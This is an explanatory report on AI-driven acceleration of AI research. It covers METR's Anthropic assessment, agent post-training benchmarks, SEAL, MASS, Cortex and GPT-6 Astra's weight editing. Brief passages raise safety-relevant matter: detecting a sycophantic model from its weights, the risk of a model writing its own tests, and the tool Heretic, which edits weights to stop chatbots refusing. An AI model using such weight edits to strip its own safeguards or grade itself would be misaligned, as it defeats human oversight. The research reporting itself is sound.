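METR tried to measure how much faster the models themselves were improving. From August to October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

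The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do and made the recent rise look steeper than it was. Overall, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

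METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This is a share of the increase in pace, not of the research itself. If the pace had doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. It also reports that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could come soon.

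Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The picture is also less clear from public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace could explain their scores, but that the unreleased models make this explanation hard to maintain.

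Salvaggio objects that the benchmarks favor tasks with automatically checkable answers, which recent training methods improve most. METR has a similar reservation about less well-defined work. The objection limits what can be concluded from the doubling but doesn't invalidate it, since writing and testing training code is largely checkable work.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In the example with two units of progress, training compute still contributes one unit, so reaching four requires three from algorithms, which takes nine times the labor. Cotra's range is about four to nine times, but she raises her estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models. The agreement between these estimates is weak evidence,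 since Cotra calls hers very uncertain and people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

### Google DeepMind's contrary report

A month before METR's assessment appeared, Google had come to a different conclusion about its own work. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for its newest model, Google found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI is automating some components of the work, but that people remain involved.

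Automating parts of model development does not necessarily speed up the whole process. An engineer may still decide what to test, have the model write all the code, and reject its first two attempts. The AI would then have done all the work as measured by lines of code, but the choice of experiment may have mattered more.

At the end of November, however, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's advances to recursive self-improvement, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*. AI agents already control part of the computing resources for developing the next Gemini models. Things may have changed since October, or the company may be using the term broadly, for any contribution by AI to a better model. In the second case, the two statements are compatible, since AI could have helped a good deal without noticeably raising the overall pace.

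The results for Anthropic and DeepMind do not contradict each other either, since they concern different companies. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers lies between the two results.

### Tests of agents that train other models

Controlled tests can show more directly which parts of the work agents do well. ParetoRSI-Gym, a benchmark by Wang, Wu and colleagues, covers post-training, which turns a model into a useful product after its initial training on text. The agent must improve a small model in mathematics, code, finance, medicine and science at once. Over five rounds, it searches a public library for datasets, selects up to 40,000 examples per round and sets a few training options, such as the step size. In each round, a fixed program then fine-tunes the model with LoRA, and the agent sees the test results before the next round starts. The final scores come from problems that the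 agent never sees.

Wang and colleagues tested three agents, each on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For each run, they took the round with the best scores on the tests the agent could see, and compared it with the starting model on the held-out problems:

| Agent | Average change in points | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | +2.3 | +9.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.6 | +3.1% |
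| CheetahClaw with DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.3 | +2.9% |

With the last agent, the models' average change was slightly negative in points but positive in relative terms, because averaging relative changes gives more weight to gains from low starting scores. The largest gain, from 23.65% to 38.46% in medicine, came partly from learning the answer format, since the starting model often failed to end its answer with the letter of an option.

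The agents also often failed to keep their gains. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and model, an earlier round had better visible scores than the last one. Mathematics scores usually fell, and one model lost 16 points with CheetahClaw even in its best round for that subject. Wang and colleagues also found that each agent favored certain datasets and chose them about as consistently for different models as for the same one. An agent that diagnosed what each model lacked would presumably vary its choices more.

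The scaffold also made a large difference. When a newer DeepSeek model did the work in all three scaffolds, one of the small models gained an average of 4.3 points with Codex, 2.6 with Claude Code and 0.2 with CheetahClaw. These are single runs, so the exact order may be due to chance.

A study from the summer of 2026, which Salvaggio describes, tested agents on whole research projects instead of post-training alone. The researchers gave agents the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the papers' authors graded the work. The agents could build the software for their experiments, but they did not use feedback well or recognize when an approach had failed and they should start over.

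## SEAL, a model that writes its own training data

The agents in ParetoRSI-Gym trained other models on datasets from a public library. In SEAL, short for Self-Adapting Language Models, a language model writes the training data itself, and a copy of the same model learns from it. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, call what the model writes a self-edit, which can contain training examples, settings for the training run, or both. The name is slightly misleading, because gradient descent still computes the new weights. In some later systems, a model writes the weight changes directly.

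### One passage through both loops

SEAL has an inner loop, which fine-tunes the model on one self-edit, and an outer loop, which trains the model to write better self-edits. The inner loop has two steps:

SE ~ LM_θ(· | C)

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

A language model with weights θ reads a passage C and writes a self-edit SE. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the self-edit then updates the weights to θ′. The updated model answers questions τ about the passage without seeing it, and its score determines a reward r.

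The outer loop uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. It looks for weights that maximize the average reward, over all passages and all the self-edits the model might write for them:

J(θ) = E_(C,τ) [ E_(SE ~ LM_θ(·|C)) [ r(SE, τ, θ) ] ]

The reward comes out of a training run followed by a test, so there is no simple formula for its slope. Zweiger and colleagues therefore treat each reward as a fixed number. With M self-edits for each of N passages, the slope of J is then roughly

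∇J(θ) ≈ (1/NM) Σ r · ∇ log p_θ(SE | C)

where p_θ(SE | C) is the probability that the model writes that self-edit, and the sum runs over all N × M of them. If good self-edits earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the rest drop out of the sum. What remains is ordinary fine-tuning on the good ones. Zweiger and colleagues also tried two more elaborate reinforcement-learning methods, but found the training unstable.

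Suppose a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of construction, and one of five questions about it asks when construction began. The passage goes through the loops as follows:

1. The model gets the passage with an instruction to list its implications, and writes five different self-edits. One of them might include the sentence "Construction of the bridge began in 1924."
2. For each self-edit, gradient descent trains a new low-rank adapter on the passage and the listed statements. It does this three times, to even out chance.
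3. Each of the 15 updated models answers the five questions without the passage, and OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 marks the answers against an answer key. Say the five self-edits get 5, 6, 4, 9 and 7 answers right out of 15.
4. The fourth self-edit wins. SEAL discards all 15 adapters and keeps only the text of the winner.
5. After 50 passages, gradient descent fine-tunes the original model to produce the 50 winning self-edits when it sees the corresponding passages. The next round starts from the resulting weights.

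So the lasting change is mainly that the model writes better lessons. Most of what it learned about the bridge disappears with the adapters. A fixed program selects what to keep by comparing scores on questions that the model did not write.

### Facts and puzzles

The first experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and passages from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset. After two rounds of the outer loop, Zweiger and colleagues tested the model on 974 questions about 200 new passages. The model either learned each passage separately or learned all 200 in one training run. These are the shares of questions it answered correctly without the passage:

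| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and Qwen's statements, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's statements | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and Qwen's statements, after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, although it contained all the facts. SEAL's statements worked about as well as those of GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. SEAL's 0.7-point lead in the first column is about seven questions out of 974, which is best read as a tie. Its 4.4-point lead in the second column is more convincing, but GPT-4.1's statements also did worse there than the untrained Qwen model's, so something other than the quality of the statements probably mattered too.

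A better instruction helped more than the outer loop did. When told to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, Qwen reached 49.4% before any reinforcement learning, higher than SEAL's 47.0%. Two rounds of the outer loop with this instruction then raised the score to 55.6%. Across the five instructions that Zweiger and colleagues tried, two rounds added between 2.5 and 11.4 points. The outer loop therefore improves the score even with a good instruction, but the comparison with GPT-4.1 used one of the weaker instructions.

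The second experiment used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few examples of one grid turning into another, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. The model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about 1 billion parameters. Its self-edit contained only training settings, not examples it had written. Four yes-or-no settings controlled how to make more examples from the given ones, for instance by rotating or resizing them. The others were the step size, the number of passes through the data, and whether to count errors on all tokens or only on the answer.

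The outer loop ran once, on 11 puzzles with 15 self-edits each. On eight new puzzles with five self-edits each, 72.5% of the self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before the outer loop. Without any change to its weights, the model solved none. With settings that people had worked out, it solved all eight, but Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve with good settings. The 72.5% therefore measures how well the model chose settings for eight suitable puzzles, and is weak evidence of its ability on ARC as a whole.

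### Forgetting, cost and the answer key

Both experiments started from the same weights for each new passage or puzzle. Zweiger and colleagues also tried keeping the changes as they taught the model eight passages one after another. Its scores on earlier passages gradually fell but did not collapse completely. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because gradient descent reduces the error only on the examples it currently has.

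For example, suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights start at 0. Training on the input (1, 1) with the target 2 moves both weights to 1. Training on the input (1, 0) with the target 3 then moves w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ at 1, because w₂ doesn't affect this error. The network now gives 4 for the first input instead of 2. The weights 3 and −1 would fit both examples, and gradient descent would have found them if the first example had stayed in the training data.

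O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) found in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* that the way facts are taught makes a large difference to how much a model forgets. They taught the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts in sequence, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. When the training data repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the model answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly after learning the last one. When the data had 24 variations on each fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly.

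More surprisingly, how well the model remembered a fact depended on the format of the training data for later facts. After ten later facts in the repetitive format, the model correctly answered 8% to 9% of questions about the original fact, however it had learned that fact. After ten facts with varied examples, it correctly answered 44% to 48%. The model also forgot less than its answers suggested. When a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it typically still kept 69% of the original increase in the statement's log-probability. SEAL's self-edits are varied by design, which may partly explain why its scores fell only gradually.

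Computing time is a more immediate obstacle. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires fine-tuning a model and then evaluating it. One round of the outer loop needs 750 such tests (50 passages, five self-edits, three repetitions), which takes about six hours on two Nvidia H100 processors. Other kinds of reinforcement learning can often calculate a reward just by comparing the model's output with a known answer.

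SEAL also needs a graded task for every passage, and most text doesn't come with questions and answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. That would remove the need for an answer key, but the model would then write both its training data and the questions used to test whether that data improved it.

### Training repeatedly on one's own output

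Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality or variety when each generation of a model learns from the previous one's output. The best-known study of it is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov and colleagues (2024). According to *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), the study found that errors accumulate at first and the model drifts away from the original data, and that rare events later disappear for good.

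Rare topics can disappear by chance when each model learns from text the previous one wrote. Suppose 1% of texts mention a certain disease, and each generation learns from 100 of the previous generation's texts. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the disease is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model never learns to mention the disease, and neither do its successors.

*Technohybridism* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that models can avoid collapse if synthetic data accumulate alongside real data instead of replacing them. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), however, warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can start a collapse, that recovery is then nearly impossible, and that stability requires a high enough share of real data. Another approach is to check a model's answers externally and train it on the ones that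 pass, which *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) studies for a simple statistical model.

SEAL has both kinds of protection. Each self-edit starts from a real passage, and the outer loop trains the model to imitate only self-edits that did well on a test. But the test rewards correct answers, not variety. Zweiger and colleagues report that the gains shrink after two rounds, apparently because the model settles on one style of self-edit, which breaks a passage into short, separate facts. The experiment ran for too few rounds to tell whether the model would collapse in a longer run.

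### MASS

MASS, the October 2026 system in which copies of one model work together, keeps its new weights from one cycle to the next. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues describe two cycles with Qwen3.6-27B. For each of eight research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy, the model searched for a written plan that divides the work among its copies. It then carried out the best plan 18 times, judged the results and kept the records of about 15 runs for fine-tuning. The training examples left out the plan, so the model had to learn to divide the work without one. After the first cycle, a program merged the low-rank adapter into the weights, and the second cycle started from the merged model.

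The new behavior became part of the weights. Without a plan in the prompt, the original model handed work to a copy of itself in 1 of 110 runs. This rose to 48 runs after one cycle and 87 after two. On three tasks not used in the fine-tuning, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rated the first-cycle model's work better than the original model's 53.9% of the time, and the second-cycle model's work better 69.9% of the time. Results on public benchmarks were mixed. The score rose from about 29% to 32% on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-driven research tasks, but fell from 37.3% to 35.2% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

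MASS needs no answer key because the model selects its own training data, but it may select examples that contain its own mistakes. The model's judgments agreed with those of the two stronger models 73% of the time at the start and 93% after two cycles, which suggests that this was not a serious problem here. However, 53.9% is only slightly better than chance, and two cycles are too few to show that the gains would continue. Fine-tuning in the first cycle alone took 19 hours on six H100s.

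### Test-time training

With test-time training, a model's weights change while it is in use. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, apply it to long documents. Their model can look back directly over only the last 8,000 tokens. To retain something of the earlier text, it takes a step of gradient descent after every 1,000 tokens:

W_i = W_(i−1) − η · (average slope of the prediction error over chunk i)

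Here η is the step size and W is the set of weights that change, which are in one MLP block in each of the last quarter of the layers. A second MLP block in each of these layers stays fixed to protect what the model learned before. The error measures how well the model predicted each next token in the document, so the correct answers come from the document itself.

An ordinary model gains little from this, since its original training did not prepare it for such updates. Tandon and colleagues therefore simulated the updates during training and adjusted the starting weights so that the model would predict well after the updates. With 8,000-token texts, this slower training took about 0.25 seconds per 1,000 tokens, compared with 0.08 for a standard model, according to *Learning Long Context at Inference*.

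With 3 billion parameters and documents of 128,000 tokens, the model predicted text slightly better than a standard model, which can look back at the whole document, and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it was bad at recalling details. It found a short code hidden in a document of that length 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the standard model, which suggests that its weights hold a rough impression of the text instead of a copy.

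No model writes training data here, and nothing checks whether an update helped. The model also returns to its original weights before the next document, so the change doesn't last and doesn't count as self-modification in the sense used in this report. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) is a little closer to SEAL because the model first selects which parts of the document to train on.

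### Moving context into the weights

Consolidation aims to make such learning permanent. A model may do well with a manual in its prompt, and the goal is for it to do equally well after the manual is gone, without getting worse at anything else. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, measure the first part with a consolidation rate:

(score after the update − score before) / (score with the text in the prompt − score before)

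If a model solves 20% of problems without the manual, 70% with it, and 60% after the update, the rate is 40/50, or 80%. A retention rate is the share of its original performance that the model keeps on other tasks.

In most cases, Cortex has the model read the text, write questions that the text might help answer, and answer them. Gradient descent then trains a copy that doesn't see the text to match these answers and the hidden states that produced them. This is distillation, or training one model to imitate another's outputs, except that the teacher is the same model with access to the text. Because the teacher's answers are the training targets, Cortex doesn't need SEAL's graded questions. It also skips SEAL's outer loop, so the model never learns to write better questions.

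To limit forgetting, one version of Cortex adds a few new weights for each lesson and leaves the old ones unchanged. It also stores earlier questions and trains on them again. After training on 50 facts in sequence, a 14-billion-parameter model had a consolidation rate of 88.9% and a retention rate of 99.8%. The best older method in the comparison had a consolidation rate of 28.5%. Each fact added about 740,000 weights, so all 50 made the model about 0.3% larger.

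Other lessons went less well. After being taught to refuse questions about certain subjects, one model kept only 76% to 83% of its score on questions it should still have answered. On a customer-service benchmark, another version of Cortex lowered the success rate from 60.3% to 56.3%, whereas putting the text in the prompt raised it to 64.7%. Fifty short facts are also a small test for a method meant to let a model keep learning for as long as it is in use.

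Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, combine consolidation with SEAL. In the first stage of "sleep", the model transfers recent learning into newly activated weights. In the second, "dreaming", it writes its own training data and earns a reward if the data help, as in SEAL. On SEAL's SQuAD test, the combined system answered 48.9% of questions correctly after learning one passage at a time, compared with 46.7% for SEAL. After learning 200 passages together, it answered 46.2% correctly, compared with 43.2% for SEAL. Without dreaming, the scores fell to 35.7% and 36.2%, so most of the gain on this test came from the part that resembles SEAL. Consolidation seems to matter more when the model learns tasks one after another. After learning to translate two unfamiliar languages in turn, the model with the most consolidation stages did almost as well on each as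 if it had learned only that one.

### Agents that only tidy their notes

Some agents also "dream" without any change to their weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a background program that reorganizes an agent's stored notes while the agent is idle. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the model that reorganizes the notes, but the trained model's output is still a set of notes.

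The easiest way to tell the two apart is to delete the notes. An agent that relied on them loses what it had learned, whereas a model that learned through SEAL or Cortex keeps it as long as it has the new weights. People can read and correct notes and undo a bad change, and notes don't overwrite what the model has already learned. But they help only if the scaffold retrieves the right one at the right time.

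## GPT-6 Astra edits the weights of a small language model

In weight-space programming, a general language model reads, repairs or writes a network's weights by reasoning about what they compute, whereas SEAL, MASS and Cortex use gradient descent to compute new weights. The term comes from Takehi and colleagues, four researchers at MIT. Their post of November 2, 2026 described how GPT-6 Astra stopped Qwen3.5-0.8B from repeating itself by editing its weights. An earlier project, *NeuroGen* (2025), had trained language models to generate weights, but Takehi and colleagues used Astra as OpenAI supplies it.

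### How Astra found and removed the fault

Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without using gradients. Qwen3.5-0.8B has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In this mode it often repeats the same few lines until it reaches the output limit, which was 32,768 tokens in this experiment. The prompt to Astra mentioned looping as a possible problem but did not suggest a solution, according to Zhi Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*.

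Astra had a Python session with the weights loaded, some practice problems and a budget of 50 forward passes. Each pass processed a batch of problems or texts, and Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that a batch could contain hundreds of examples. The session lasted 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during a service outage, and Astra ran Python 80 times.

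Takehi and colleagues published the full logs, from which Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, describes the main steps:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. One text in each pair contained productive reasoning, and the other was a version of it that went in circles.
2. It ran all eight texts through Qwen and recorded the hidden state of every token at one layer, a list of 1,024 numbers.
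3. It averaged the hidden states of the looping texts and of the productive texts, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result, u, is the direction in which the hidden state moves when the model loops.
4. It edited the output matrices of the MLP blocks in layers 15 and 19, so that they would no longer push the hidden state in that direction.
5. It tested different versions of the edit on fresh batches of practice problems.

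If hidden states had only two numbers, the averages might be (4, 1) for looping texts and (1, 1) for productive ones. The difference is (3, 0), so u = (1, 0).

The edit uses the formula for removing a direction from a weight matrix, W′ = W − αuuᵀW. Suppose that W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), and that α = 0.5. For the input (1, 1), the original matrix gives the output (3, 1). The edit then works as follows:

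- The product uuᵀ has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so uuᵀW keeps only the part of W that writes along u, with the rows (2, 1) and (0, 0).
- Subtracting half of that from W leaves W′ with the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1).
- For the same input, W′ gives (1.5, 1), so only the part along u has changed.

With α = 1, the output would be (0, 1), which has no component along u. With α = 6, it would be (−15, 1), which has a large component in the direction opposite to u.

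Astra found that the opposite push worked better than simply removing the direction. These are its results on practice problems, as Barry gives them:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Whole matrix, α = 1 | 33% |
| Whole matrix, α = 2 | 43% |
| Whole matrix, α = 3 | 48% |
| A random direction instead of u | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The last row shows the final edit. Each of the two matrices has 3,584 columns, one for each hidden unit in the MLP block, and Astra changed only the 64 in each that wrote the most along u on looping text. Each column has 1,024 weights, so the edit changed 64 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

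When only some columns are edited, the push depends on how much the input uses those columns. In the small example, applying α = 6 to the first column alone changes it from (2, 0) to (−10, 0). The input (1, 1) then gives (−9, 1), but the input (0, 1), which doesn't use that column, still gives (1, 1). Editing columns that are mainly active during loops should therefore have less effect on ordinary reasoning.

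Astra found the direction in about 15 minutes but spent about eight hours choosing the columns and the strength. It wrote the change and used its own tests to choose the final version. Takehi and colleagues then measured the effect on held-out problems.

### What the edit improved

Franzen gives these results from the researchers' documentation:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
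| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The last row largely explains the others, because a model that never stops reasoning gives no answer, whether the task is a competition problem or a request to write exactly three paragraphs. Takehi and colleagues write that fixing the loops lets the model finish answers it could already work out, which is not the same as making it better at mathematics.

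Two further results support this explanation. Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, but its MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. When Astra had fewer passes for Qwen, it did not stop the loops and the score hardly rose. With 10 passes, 87.2% of answers still hit the limit and the score was 12.3%. With 25 passes, the figures were 86.4% and 14.1%, according to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026).

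More passes did not always help. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that the IFEval score was 49.0% with 10 passes but 39.9% with 25. Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once with each budget, so the success with 50 passes might be partly due to luck.

The edit works, as several people have confirmed by testing the published version. On MATH-500, Barry measured a rise from 7.0% to 50.9%, and Jonathan Coletti measured a rise from 7.4% to 50.2%. *A Bias in Disguise* reports 52.1% for the edited model. These tests do not show how often Astra would find an equally good edit if it started again.

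### Other ways to stop the loops

The simplest alternative is to turn thinking mode off. Qwen's developers ship the model that way and warn in the documentation that it is prone to loops when thinking is on. A user who reran the experiment found that the unedited model, with thinking off and the recommended settings, scored between 44.0% and 51.7% on MATH-500, depending on how one counts answers. Only 6 of its 2,000 answers hit the token limit, compared with about 1,860 under the original settings. Novaknown reports that Coletti also tested the edited model with thinking off, and it scored lower than the unedited one by 2.2 points on MATH-500, 1.4 on GSM8K and 1.7 on IFEval.

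Someone who only wanted the small model to solve more problems could therefore have turned thinking off. Takehi and colleagues reply that this raises the score but doesn't fix the weights. That is a fair defense of the experiment, which tested whether Astra could find and repair a fault, but a weaker one of the headline figure, since a reader would naturally take "7.9% to 48.1%" as a gain over the model's normal performance.

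The original experiment did not compare Astra's edit with ordinary training, but *A Bias in Disguise* does. Gradient descent on the model's own correct answers changed between 140 and 139,750 weights and took two to nine minutes on one graphics processor. Fifty examples were enough. At the full limit of 32,768 tokens, the trained edits scored about 45.6%, compared with 52.1% for Astra's. The trained edits did better at shorter limits, with 39.5% compared with 6.7% at about 4,000 tokens, so the model with Astra's edit still needs many tokens to reach an answer.

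With Astra's edit and a half-strength version of the trained edit combined, the model scored 62.2% and used half as many tokens as with Astra's edit alone. This is the best evidence that thinking mode is worth repairing, because the unedited model scored much lower with thinking off. The result also suggests that Astra's edit left much of the fault in place.

Barry replaced the longest part of Astra's search with a linear program, a standard way of finding the best solution when all the conditions are linear. Every changed column moves along the same direction u, so the whole edit to a layer comes down to one number per column. Call these numbers v. If h is the list of activations of the layer's hidden units, the edit adds (v · h)u to the hidden state. Barry looked for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values that met two conditions as nearly as possible:

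- v · h ≤ −δ on tokens from loops, so that the edit pushes away from looping by at least δ;
- |v · h| ≤ ε on tokens from productive reasoning, so that the edit hardly affects them.

Minimizing the sum of absolute values tends to make most of the numbers exactly zero, which picks the columns automatically. Standard software did the calculation in a few minutes, while Astra had spent eight hours on trial and error. The resulting edit changed only eight columns per layer. With Astra's direction, the edited model scored 51.7% on MATH-500, about the same as with Astra's own edit. With a direction that a simple repetition detector had found in Qwen's answers, it scored 47.8%. However, both versions used the two layers that Astra had chosen, and Barry already knew what a successful edit looked like.

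### Weight editing before Astra

People had been editing language models by formula for years. ROME, from 2022, changes one fact in a model, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, with a rank-one edit to the output matrix of an MLP block. Its successor MEMIT spreads changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. Both use gradient descent to find the output that the matrix should produce, then calculate the new weights with a formula. Researchers designed both methods, and a program applies them.

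Astra's recipe is closer to activation steering, which changes what a model does by adding a vector to its hidden state during the forward pass. The weights normally stay fixed. Zhi Wang and colleagues, at UC San Diego, show that Astra's edit is a special case of this. For an edit to the whole matrix, the algebra is short:

W′h = Wh − α(uᵀWh)u

uᵀWh is a single number, the amount that the unedited layer would write along u, so the edited layer gives its old output plus a multiple of a fixed vector. Adding a line to the inference code would produce the same answers without changing the weight file. The practical advantage of editing the weights is that anyone who loads the file gets the change without special code. The gradient-trained edit in *A Bias in Disguise* is also a form of steering, since adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model works as well as an edit confined to the same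 three channels.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (2026) that a competent researcher would have done what Astra did: write looping and non-looping texts, take the difference and reduce the weights responsible. The open-source tool Heretic already does something similar to stop chatbots from refusing requests. He compares weight editing to changing a compiled program by hand, which is possible but rarely the best way to improve software, and expects AI to help more by improving training.

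Goedecke is probably right about the method, but Astra did more than apply a method it was given. It confirmed that loops were the main problem, designed the texts, chose the layers and ran a control with a random direction. Zhi Wang and colleagues found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real answers did, and Barry's 51.7% and 47.8% also suggest this. Wang and colleagues also improved on the edit by training the part that determines how hard to push. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, says that human engineers write code like this all the time, but that AI models of a year or two earlier would have failed.

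The skill could therefore matter even though the technique is old. Fan and colleagues later had a model use the same kind of edit on its own weights. But Astra's results give little support to the prediction by Takehi and colleagues that language models will soon replace algorithms such as gradient descent for optimizing weights. Astra needed many hours to fix one fault that the small model's documentation describes, and it could not add an ability that the model lacked.

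### The other seven experiments

The conditions varied a lot between experiments. Honnibal's main complaint is that the post's summary makes them sound like one ability, when only three of the eight had Astra work from a printout of the weights. Honnibal and Maier give these details of the other seven:

| Task | Weights | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | Printed weights | 4 of 4 |
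| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | Printed weights | 3 of 3 |
| Name the language of a text model | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a car controller | 172,000 | Printed weights, one recorded failure | 0% to 100% success |
| Write networks for three simple games | 20,000 | The game's code | Beat the trained network in one game |
| Write a network for 9×9 Go | 1.5 million | Python, up to 50 passes | Beat a trained network of the same size |
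| Find the sycophantic model in a pair | 270 million | Python | Failed |

The car had to back up before it could jump over a strip. The original controller failed in all 256 attempts. Astra changed 3.5% of its weights in a single reply, without running anything, and the edited controller succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts. This is a stronger demonstration of working directly with weights than the Qwen repair, but it is only one edit to one small network.

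In the last experiment, Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models had learned to flatter users. When it could also see the models' attention patterns on texts it chose, it was right all three times, a result that guessing would produce one time in eight.

### Writing a network from nothing

For the game networks, Astra received the game's code and a description of an empty network, and replied with 20,486 numbers. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, the resulting network scored 517 points on average. A network that Takehi and colleagues had trained for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, scored 25. In Asterix, Astra's network scored 53 and the PPO network scored 55. In Seaquest, Astra's network scored 53 and the PPO network scored 89.

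In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated this at the Alan Turing Institute in London. Three new Breakout networks from Astra scored 514, 550 and 307. To check that Astra had not memorized a network, they asked for versions of the game with the board mirrored or upside down. The new networks averaged 515 on both, while the network for the normal game scored almost nothing on either. But the comparison with training is less impressive than it looks, because the score of 25 probably reflects poor training settings. Other researchers have reported about 679 points for a well-tuned PPO network.

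Goworek and colleagues also worked out what Astra had written. Only 815 of the weights in the original Breakout network are nonzero. The first layer calculates where the ball will land, and the second moves the paddle there. Some weights are as large as 1,000, which makes a unit act like a switch. Suppose a unit computes 1,000 × (paddle column − landing column) and passes the result through a curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The unit outputs 1 if the paddle is at least one column too far right and −1 if it is at least one column too far left. Another layer can turn these values into "move left" and "move right".

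The network is, in effect, a small program. Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra each translated it back into Python without running the network, and both programs produced the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. The network does not use the bricks at all. Older models could already write the program but not the network. Claude Opus 5's Breakout program scored 580, while its network scored about 31. Astra's main new ability was therefore turning a program into weights.

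Software can do that step as well. Tracr, released in 2023, is a compiler that turns programs in a special language into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It was built to produce networks with known workings, for testing methods of interpreting trained ones. Astra's output is similar, but Astra starts from a game's code and has to invent the strategy as well. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) rebuilt 21 written networks for language tasks that Singh and colleagues had released, and found that 99% of the weights were exactly zero. It also tested models on unpublished games. The networks the models wrote coped with new levels better than networks trained on the levels the models had seen, because the models could read rules in the game's code that those levels did not show. The written networks came close to the models' own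 Python programs but did not beat them.

Most tasks that people train networks to do can't be written as a short program. Goworek and colleagues tested one such task by asking Astra for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, without showing it any images. Its three networks averaged 49.6% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. Comparing each image with the average picture of every digit gives 82.0%, and ordinary training of the same network gives 96.7%. Astra can therefore turn a general idea of what digits look like into weights that partly work, but a few minutes of training on real examples gives much better results.

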